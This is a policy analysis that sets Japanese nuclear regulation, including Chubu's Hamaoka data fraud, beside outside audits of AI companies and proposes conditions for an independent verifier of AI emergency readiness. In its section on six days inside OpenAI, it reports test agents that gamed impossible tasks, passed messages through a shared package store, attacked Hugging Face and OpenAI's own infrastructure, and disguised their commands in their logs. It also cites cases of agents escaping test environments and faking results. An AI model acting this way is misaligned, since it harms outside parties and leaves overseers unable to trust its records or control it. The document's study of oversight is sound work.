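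Hiroshi Yamagata, a professor of safety engineering, suggested in The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026) that the work was so specialised that nobody else at the company checked it. Nobody at the NRA checked it either. The NRA had more engineers than NISA and no reason to please Chubu, yet it accepted a false figure because it relied on the company's account of its own calculations. Changes to a regulator's legal status do least to reduce this kind of dependence.

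On 24 November 2026 Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member of the lower house, pressed the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, to have the agency run its own analyses. According to *Shimbun Akahata* (2026), the party's newspaper, Tatsumi cited the lawyers' report as evidence that Chubu's staff had feared such cross-checks most. Yamanaka replied that the NRA would not run them but was considering requiring companies to keep important data traceable.

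One argument for his answer is that companies are responsible for their own safety. Another is that repeating every calculation would slow reviews that already take years. The NRA's one prominent attempt to repeat a company's calculation was also awkward. In 2016, after Shimazaki questioned the method behind the estimate for Kansai Electric's Ohi plant, the secretariat recalculated it and got a result that did not match the company's. The NRA kept the company's figure.

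Rerunning a few assessments chosen at random, without telling the company which, would deter fraud with little extra work, so the NRA would not have to repeat them all. Traceable records are useful only if the company cannot alter them, and Chubu altered records while officials were questioning it.

Chubu Electric is still being penalised for the data fraud at Hamaoka. On 27 October 2026 the Shizuoka District Court dismissed a suit by residents who wanted the reactors kept shut, ruling that there was no longer any prospect of a restart. Jiji Press (2026) reported that the presiding judge said Chubu had in effect obtained the NRA's assessment by fraud. On 6 November METI ordered the company to improve its operations (The Straits Times, *Japan nuclear plant operator Chubu Electric ordered to improve operations after data fraud*). Chubu submitted its improvement plan on 26 November and announced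 disciplinary action against seven former executives (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026)).

On 1 December Japanese media, citing unnamed sources, reported that the NRA's secretariat had graded the fraud at the most serious of its four levels. Xinhua, which relayed the reports, added that the authorities expected to penalise Chubu before the end of the year.

### What the IAEA reviewers found

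The IAEA first reviewed the NRA in January 2016. Claims Journal (2016) reports that the 17-member team credited the NRA with independence and transparency but wanted stronger inspections and more competent staff. Japan had tightened its standards after the accident but left the law on inspections mostly unchanged. The Diet amended that law in 2017, and since April 2020 inspectors have had free access to plants and to companies' records. This replaced the checklist inspections that the private inquiry had criticised.

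A second full review ran from 26 January to 6 February 2026, with 18 experts from 17 countries and five IAEA staff. According to the NRA, they found clear leadership and transparent decisions. They recommended that the NRA match the strictness of its rules more consistently to the size of the risk, especially in licensing, and plan its staffing over several years to keep the expertise needed for independent decisions. Japan's ambassador, Atsushi Kaifu, said in his *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (2026) that the mission had observed a highly independent regulator. Japan received the final report on 6 May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026).

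The reviewers also thought the NRA's meetings with all the operators to discuss the results of emergency drills could be a model for other countries. Operators must hold drills and report on them, and the NRA evaluates the results. NISA's drills had not included equipment failures, and at the July 2025 meeting the companies described a shared database of such failures for use in drill scenarios.

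The 2026 team arrived three weeks after Chubu's announcement. It judged the NRA's decision-making favourably, which is compatible with what happened at Hamaoka because an independent regulator can decide openly and without pressure but still rely on false data. As with the 2007 review of NISA, reviewers on a two-week visit are also more likely to notice a gap in the law than a false calculation.

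### The complaint of isolation

Many in the industry think the NRA has too little contact with the companies. George Apostolakis, a former commissioner of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told the ten-year investigation that the NRA had needed to show its independence, "so they isolated themselves". He thought its rules were killing the industry.

Suzuki developed this into a criticism of "homework" regulation, a term he took from Tsuyoshi Shiina, who had worked for NAIIC. Under this approach, he argued, the NRA sets detailed tasks, the company completes them, and both treat a pass as proof of safety. The company has no incentive to do more than the tasks require, and the regulator has to foresee every danger itself. Companies that the public does not trust also find it hard to propose better methods in public meetings. Suzuki feared a new myth of safety. He wanted the NRA to set goals,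 let operators choose how to meet them, and discuss risks with them as Japan's financial regulator does with banks.

His worry about a new myth is reasonable. Governments have cited the NRA's approval as grounds for restarting reactors. But in July 2014, when the NRA was about to pass Sendai, Shunichi Tanaka said that it had checked compliance with the standards and that he would not call the plant safe.

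The proposed remedy, setting goals and leaving the means to the operators, is less convincing. Japan left the means to them in 1992, when the NSC made severe-accident measures voluntary, and the results were poor. Goals work only if the regulator can tell whether a company's chosen method meets them, which takes more expertise than checking its work against set requirements. At Hamaoka, Chubu chose its own method, and the NRA could not tell that the company's description of it was false.

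The journalist Takaaki Ishii (2026), in a column for the *Sankei* newspaper, blamed the fraud partly on the NRA's demands and its lack of dialogue with Chubu. He noted that, according to the outside lawyers, Chubu's staff had thought it unrealistic to prepare for the very strong and unlikely shaking that officials raised. The lawyers connected the fraud to pressure from senior management over delays, but they dated its start to around 2012 at the latest. The NRA had not yet written its standards or received Chubu's applications by then, so slow reviews cannot have started the fraud, though they may have prolonged it.

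The NRA is less isolated from industry than it was. In the year to February 2026, its staff held five technical meetings with companies about replacement reactors and five about fusion, and reported on both to the commissioners. On 20 February, five weeks after it stopped the Hamaoka review, the NRA began consulting operators on how to simplify licensing. Operators can supply knowledge the NRA lacks, but they also have an interest in which requirements it relaxes.

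## Who checks AI companies' safety claims today, and on whose terms

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, hold nearly all the evidence about whether those systems are safe, much as Chubu held the evidence behind its earthquake estimates for Hamaoka. Japan's nuclear regulators had legal authority over the utilities, but in 2026 almost everyone who examined an AI company from outside needed its consent.

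Most of these examinations cover model risk, meaning what an AI system can do and whether it might work against its users. Few cover emergency readiness, which is the proven ability of companies and governments to detect, contain and shut down AI systems in an emergency while keeping essential services running.

### Evaluators invited by the companies

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, released in 2023, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The groups apply their own methods to a particular question, such as how well a model can carry out a cyberattack. The most prominent group is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts access to the models and free use of them, according to its *Featured Research*.

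For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

METR has still criticised its hosts in public. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of AI that automates AI research, and wrote in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected that Anthropic relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and loosely worded questions. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed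 the company's own early-warning threshold.

On the same day, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed staff, and saw data on training, computing and unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusions, although METR was free to state them.

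Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI companies usually share non-public information under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Some of the paper's contributors work for evaluators, which would gain from more auditing.

The paper grades audits on four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the lowest, at which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and according to the paper, the top two levels are not yet feasible. A fraud like Chubu's would therefore have a fair chance of fooling someone auditing an AI company too.

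### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access", and OpenAI said within days that assessors should have editorial independence.

The companies were less generous in the negotiations that followed. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic seems to have softened its position with some evaluators by 8 October. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said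 it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

Accenture's independence is the most doubtful. Anthropic pays it directly, and the two companies have a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Other evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but as a business partner it still has a reason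 to avoid embarrassing Anthropic.

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ between organisations, and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published its own in some detail.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week review, starting in early December, of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. OpenAI approves each member of the team. Transluce can ask for more access, which OpenAI can refuse, and will publish its requests and any refusals. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted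 findings.

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". It is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces that attack mainly to an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. If Transluce found a similar problem in such a model, the board committee would learn of it but the public would not.

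Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

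METR will study undesirable behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the study would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

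Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, welcomed the agreements but concluded that they do not meet Altman's commitment. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

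### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. AI agents are models that can use software tools on their own.

The test, ExploitGym, required each agent to attack a piece of software through a specified flaw. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and noticed that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.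 The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, visited OpenAI at its request. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They spent six days on the company's premises, starting with two at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, first to clarify how it had assembled the data and then to provide a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps.

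The investigators obtained more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the raw chains of thought. OpenAI's staff also answered questions during an unusually busy period. This was far more access than outsiders normally get, and the investigators praised the company for it.

However, the material was too large for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that the AI agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

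The records were also partly false. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, the agents under investigation had disguised some of their commands as different ones. All the forgeries they found were small, but the investigators had to reconstruct the attack from these records.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and kept several subjects out of scope:

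- earlier incidents during training
- the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure
- how OpenAI had investigated the attack
- what it planned to change afterwards

The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased others. They wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

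They also disclosed in a footnote that METR needs good working relationships with AI companies. They knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and this affected their judgement calls about drafting and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. The admission is rare, and it is useful because it shows how voluntary access can soften a report without the company asking for anything.

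OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working as OpenAI's own adviser. The outside investigations describe in detail how the agents cooperated but give much less detail on how OpenAI responded. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not known its agents were carrying out the attack. According to OpenAI's own chronology, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents stopped early on 12 July, but the researchers could not say why. An inquiry into emergency readiness would have had to establish whether anyone at OpenAI stopped the agents deliberately.

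Unlike the Diet commission, Wijk and colleagues had no legal power to demand documents. When they found their first data incomplete, they got more only because OpenAI chose to supply it. If OpenAI had refused, they could only have reported the refusal. But they understood the technology far better than most of the Diet commission's members understood reactors. A commission with legal powers but without such specialists might have obtained all the transcripts and understood little of them.

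METR later called for outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers had defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, has by law.

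In the United States, the people who can compel an AI company to hand over documents are mostly law enforcers. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the industry. In November California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to disclose internal documents that no evaluator would see, but its purpose is to establish liability, and the parties may settle before much becomes public.

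### Government institutes and new laws

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is part of the government's science department. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. Taxpayers fund both, so neither needs money from the companies, but both rely on developers to volunteer models for testing before release. In late 2024 they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI and published the results. Neither can block a release, which makes them more like the NSC than NISA.

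Some American states have begun to legislate on private checkers, which several of the laws call independent verification organisations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys the laws and bills. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, allows an organisation to get a state designation if it shows expertise, independence and documented methods. It does not require any developer to undergo an evaluation. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

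Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires large developers to have their assessments of catastrophic risk independently audited every year, starting in 2028. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan federal bill introduced that month, would require an assessment every six months. Assessors licensed through the Commerce Department would verify that the developer was reducing catastrophic risks.

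Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which has no legal force. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that they had agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord.

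None of the checkers in the table can order a developer to change, pause or shut down a system.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the checker may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited evaluators, such as METR | Developer | METR takes no fee but uses free model access | What the developer agrees to share | Its own conclusions, after the developer's redactions |
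| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Anthropic pays Accenture; nonprofits would use their own funds | "Employee-like" access for METR | Known evaluators decide; Anthropic may approve reports by new firms |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | OpenAI | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers its computing | Selected models, records and staff | Their own conclusions, after redactions; Transluce nothing on internal-only models |
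| UK and US government institutes | Government | Taxpayers | Models that developers submit | Results of some tests |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer, if it wants an evaluation | Presumably the developer | What the developer agrees to share | Whatever the two sides agree |
| Illinois SB 315 | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | No practice until 2028 | No practice until 2028 |
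| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Commerce Department would license the pool | Open until Congress acts | Open until Congress acts | Open until Congress acts |
| White House accord | Company | Presumably the company | Largely up to the company | Largely up to the company |

### How much of this concerns emergencies

Very little of this work tests what a company would do in an emergency. METR's study of Anthropic measured the speed of research. The government institutes have mostly tested what models can do, and Transluce is assessing the quality of OpenAI's own tests.

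Detection gets the most attention. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch a model working against the company. METR has already stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring, and the two have provisionally agreed on another exercise. These checks could show whether an alarm would go off, but not whether anyone would respond overnight or how long it would take to stop several thousand agents.

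Containment has come up mainly after failures, as in July. None of these arrangements has a published scope that includes a timed shutdown or a test of how quickly a company would notify its victims, other developers and the authorities, whereas NISA's drills did rehearse notification. Auditors in Illinois might include shutdown and notification tests from 2028 if they interpret catastrophic risk broadly. All the arrangements examine companies, so they don't check whether governments could act on a warning and keep essential services going in an emergency.

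### The developers' reasons and the replies

Companies control publication mainly for secrecy. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in METR's November study. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was warning about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

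This is a better argument than a nuclear utility could usually make, since publishing the height of a possible tsunami does not help anyone cause one. But a company can also use it to hide an embarrassing fact. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a shorter one to outsiders. OpenAI has adopted part of this by sending Transluce's full findings to a board committee, though that committee is part of the company being assessed and is not a public authority.

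Companies also worry that an evaluator who has worked at one laboratory might carry its methods to a rival, and Anthropic adds that some information could help malicious people. According to Reuters, the remedies under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Screening staff for security risks is reasonable, since banks and weapons laboratories do it too. Company observers are harder to justify, because employees are less likely to speak openly in front of them. Von Arx values interviews because employees tell outsiders what they have missed.

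The third reason is that few people know how to do this work. Anthropic told Reuters that it wants more control over reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models operate. After the Hugging Face investigation, Greenblatt admitted that researchers lack good methods for overseeing many agents working together. A ban on serving two laboratories at once would make the shortage of experts worse.

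But a shortage of experts does not explain why the company being evaluated should choose among them. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluation now depends on the goodwill of a few companies, which exposes the whole field to capture. Some of these writers run evaluation organisations, so they have a stake in changing this. Their worry is still reasonable, since a similar dependence on TEPCO's knowledge shaped the 1993 blackout decision.

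## What independence a verifier of AI emergency readiness would need

No published agreement between an AI company and its outside evaluators includes a timed shutdown. Suppose a parliament wanted to change this and set up a verifier to check claims of readiness by witnessing tests and examining records, and to report its findings. A company might claim that it can stop all its AI agents within 15 minutes, or a health ministry might claim that its hospitals can work for a week without their AI systems. The failures in Japan suggest ten conditions that the verifier would have to meet before the public could rely on its reports. The evidence is much stronger for some conditions than for others, and each has drawbacks.

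### Separation, appointment and money

When NISA opposed the new emergency standards in 2006, it was partly protecting its own ministry's fuel programme. A verifier should therefore stand outside any ministry that promotes AI or buys a lot of it. Two American federal proposals, the FRONTIER AI Act and a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would instead have the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote American business, license the organisations that assess AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the licensing body could sit outside government, which would protect it from political shifts and limits on public salaries. But a verifier far from the ministries would find it harder to get secret intelligence or to work with the officials who would manage a real emergency. Separation alone is also not enough, as the NSC's handling of the blackout question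 showed.

The tested party should have no say in who the verifier is or how long it stays. The evidence from Japan supports this condition indirectly, through the career incentives of NISA's officials. The problem is more direct with AI because the companies choose their own evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an administrator assign evaluators instead. A company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but it could not choose the replacement.

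Kalkar and colleagues describe how the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, protects its members from dismissal. A trust holds the members' contracts, and trustees on fixed terms must agree before anyone can end one. If the verifier also tests the government, the cabinet is one of the parties being tested, so parliament would have to make the appointments, as NAIIC recommended for the new nuclear regulator. However, parliaments can leave posts empty or give them to party loyalists, and fixed terms also protect incompetent members.

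Fukushima offers little evidence about how fees affect a verifier's independence, because NISA was a government agency and TEPCO could not threaten to stop paying it. Finance provides a better precedent. Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if they did not get the top rating. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the law to make AI companies pay into a pooled fund, whose administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them for completing stages of the work, never for a particular result. American law already requires listed companies to pay for the body that oversees their auditors, and drug makers to pay for the review of new medicines.

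Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture, though the company says pooled or government funding would be better. But a compulsory fund would need legislation, and its administrator would become a new target for lobbying. Brundage and colleagues think alternatives to payment by the audited company are urgently needed, but they recommend no particular model because there is little evidence about how well any of them works.

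### What a bad report costs the auditor

An invented example shows how much pressure an ordinary contract can create. An auditor earns 2 million a year from one AI company. The company renews the contract with a probability of 90% after a good report and 40% after a bad one. If every report is good, the auditor can expect to earn over five years

2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) = about 8.2 million.

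If the first report is bad and all the later ones are good, it can expect

2 × (1 + 0.4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³)) = about 4.8 million.

One honest unfavorable report thus costs the auditor about 3.4 million, or 1.7 years of fees, even though nobody has offered a bribe and the fee for each report is the same whatever it concludes. The auditor in the example still complies with the rule against payment that depends on results in AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association founded by METR, Transluce and other evaluators.

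The loss depends on the gap between the two renewal rates, which is a guess. If the company renewed 80% of the time after a bad report, the loss would be only about 0.7 million. The loss also matters less to an auditor with many clients. Regulators of financial auditors often start to worry when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below such a limit, because there are few leading AI companies.

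Suppose instead that an inspector rechecks reports, and that an auditor caught passing a company wrongly loses its licence. After the first year's report, the auditor can expect another 6.2 million if the report was good and 2.8 million if it was bad. A false pass still pays unless the inspector would catch it more than

1 − 2.75 / 6.19 = about 56%

of the time. That is a lot to ask of any inspector. If an administrator assigned the work and ignored the results when doing so, the two sums would be equal and the temptation would disappear.

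Evaluators that take no fee still have to weigh the risk of losing access to the company. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 cannot stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged the same problem with their own report on OpenAI. A pooled fund would not solve this problem, so the verifier would need a right of access that the company could not withdraw.

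### Staff who can judge, and rules on job changes

NISA and the NSC relied on company engineers and industry-supported professors. A verifier needs people who can run a test and interpret the result without asking the company's experts. For a shutdown drill, that means engineers who have managed large computing clusters and know where an AI agent might keep running unnoticed. They must also do the work themselves. The NRA had plenty of engineers but still accepted Chubu's false earthquake figures without repeating the calculation.

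Few people can verify AI emergency readiness. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised organisations assessing leading AI systems had a few hundred full-time staff between them. METR had between 21 and 50, and Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. Many other experts work for the AI companies or own shares in them. Former employees may not be able to sell those shares quickly because several of the companies are private.

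Japan's no-return rule works in only one direction. Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period both for people who leave a company to audit it and for auditors who go to work for a company. Where a long ban would exclude too many people, they would let recent employees advise on narrow technical questions but not lead an audit. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He imagines a company offering an evaluator four times his salary during the evaluation.

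Requiring evaluators to disclose job offers and step aside while considering them would have little downside, but a long ban on moving between verifiers and the organizations they evaluate would shrink the pool of evaluators. In a hypothetical field of 300 people where 30 make such a move each year, a two-year ban would keep about 60 of them out of verification work at any time. The evidence from Japan that a ban would be worth this loss is again only indirect.

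### Records, scenarios and dates

The case for a right to compel records is the best documented, because NAIIC needed its legal powers to get the blackout papers. NAIIC also recommended that the Diet appoint an agency with the right to investigate on site and to monitor every operator's risk management and safety standards.

For AI, Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitrator to make binding decisions on access. They would also let an evaluator report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company could not pass by withholding documents. Brundage and colleagues go further and would have auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without justification, as financial auditors do. Their rule suits emergency readiness better, because a company that cannot produce the record of its last shutdown test is probably not ready.

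The verifier's right to records has to extend to suppliers. Kalkar and colleagues recount how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on a private firm's developers to answer requests for data, and failed to give the state auditor credible and complete information. Government departments that buy AI systems could face the same problem. A store of AI companies' records would attract spies, so the verifier might have to read the most sensitive records on the companies' premises without taking copies.

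NISA wrote its drill scenarios from the same plans that the drills were supposed to test. NAIIC found that TEPCO's risk meetings covered losing public trust and running its reactors less, but never a severe accident. A verifier of AI emergency readiness should therefore decide which failures to simulate. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and success criteria, and to write them down before seeing any results.

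Reuters reports that OpenAI wants companies and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing. Agreeing on access in advance is sensible, but a company that has agreed on the scope of an emergency drill knows roughly what will go wrong. The verifier could publish the pass mark and keep the scenario secret.

A verifier would also need to be able to hold drills without notice. When the Fukushima accident began, TEPCO's chairman and president were both away and out of reach, and they had different ideas of how the company's emergency organisation worked. Both would probably have been at work for a drill on a date they had agreed to. But surprise tests can harm people if they interrupt a service someone needs, and the Chernobyl accident began during a safety test. A verifier would therefore have to start with small parts of a system and give someone the authority to stop the drill.

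### Publication

The NSC kept its 1993 blackout report from the public, and regulators can also stop a company from releasing information. According to a TEPCO record that NAIIC found, the company did not announce a rise in pressure in Unit 3 on 14 March 2011 because NISA had banned the announcement. The prime minister's office had asked only to be told what was in TEPCO's announcements. A verifier should therefore publish by default, and neither the company nor the government should be able to veto a finding.

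AI evaluators are rarely free to publish all their findings. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and the verifier's overseer, and giving the public a statement of what the evaluators tested, the result and its limits.

Drill results should be easier to publish than research on how a company trains its models, because how long a shutdown took reveals almost nothing about training. An attacker may, however, learn from the results that a company is slow to respond. The verifier could give the company a set period to fix the weakness, then publish the results even if it had not been fixed. Security researchers who find flaws in software commonly allow 90 days.

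### Deadlines and orders

NISA let TEPCO reschedule its own backcheck. Someone other than the tested party should set the deadline and have to give public reasons for any extension. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least once a quarter and a clear route for escalating problems. According to Kalkar and colleagues, leading AI developers release a new model about every two months, so an annual audit would cover about six releases. Frequent deadlines encourage rushed and repetitive reports, but the backcheck suggests that letting the tested party move its deadline is worse.

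The verifier's findings must also reach someone who can order a fix. The NSC could only make recommendations, and NISA never issued the order that TEPCO needed. Kalkar and colleagues would treat an evaluator's findings as evidence and leave the consequences to regulators, courts and insurers. This division makes sense because a verifier that designed the remedy would later have to judge its own work. But findings can go unanswered if nobody has a duty to respond, so the regulator should have to accept or reject each one in writing by a set date.

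A regulator's power to intervene can be useless if the threshold for using it is too high. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic floated to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model. The risk would have to be one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A company could fail every shutdown drill without meeting this threshold, because it could fail them when no danger was imminent. Similarly, the batteries at Fukushima Daiichi posed no imminent danger until the water reached them. If the threshold were too low, however, a regulator could halt useful services over a trivial fault.

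### Who watches the verifier

The NRA's contacts with METI over reactor lifetimes came to light only through a leak, so a verifier of AI emergency readiness should itself be overseen. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modeled on the American board that inspects financial auditors. It would be a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

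Kalkar and colleagues propose that the overseer review a random sample of evaluations, the most consequential ones, and any that drew credible complaints, but never carry out evaluations itself. A reserve fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest borrowing a practice from forensic laboratories, which slip simulated cases into routine work to see whether analysts get them right. An overseer could similarly arrange for a drill to contain a known fault and check whether the verifier reported it.

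This body would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts, and somebody would have to watch it too. Publication helps by letting outsiders check both bodies. Oversight matters more under some current laws and bills because they give a good report legal value. In Connecticut's pilot scheme, a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case, so a lenient verifier could hurt people with genuine claims. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct.

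### One shutdown drill, two verifiers

In this imaginary example, a company runs 4,000 AI agents on its own research and claims it can stop all of them within 15 minutes of an alarm. Two verifiers test the claim, one on terms the company negotiated and the other under the conditions described above.

| | Dependent verifier | Independent verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Tuesday at 10:00, agreed a month ahead | Sunday at 03:00, without notice |
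| Scenario | One agent misbehaves and the control software works | A harmless agent planted by the verifier misbehaves and the control software is down |
| Pass mark | "Substantially all" agents stop within 15 minutes | Every agent stops within 15 minutes |
| Number of agents | 4,000, from the company's list | 4,250, from computing records |
| Effect on customers | Outside the scope | One hospital ward works without the company's system for a day |
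| Result | 3,940 agents stop within 9 minutes | 4,000 agents stop after 50 minutes, the other 250 after 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Report | Pass, after the company comments on a draft | Fail, with both times published |

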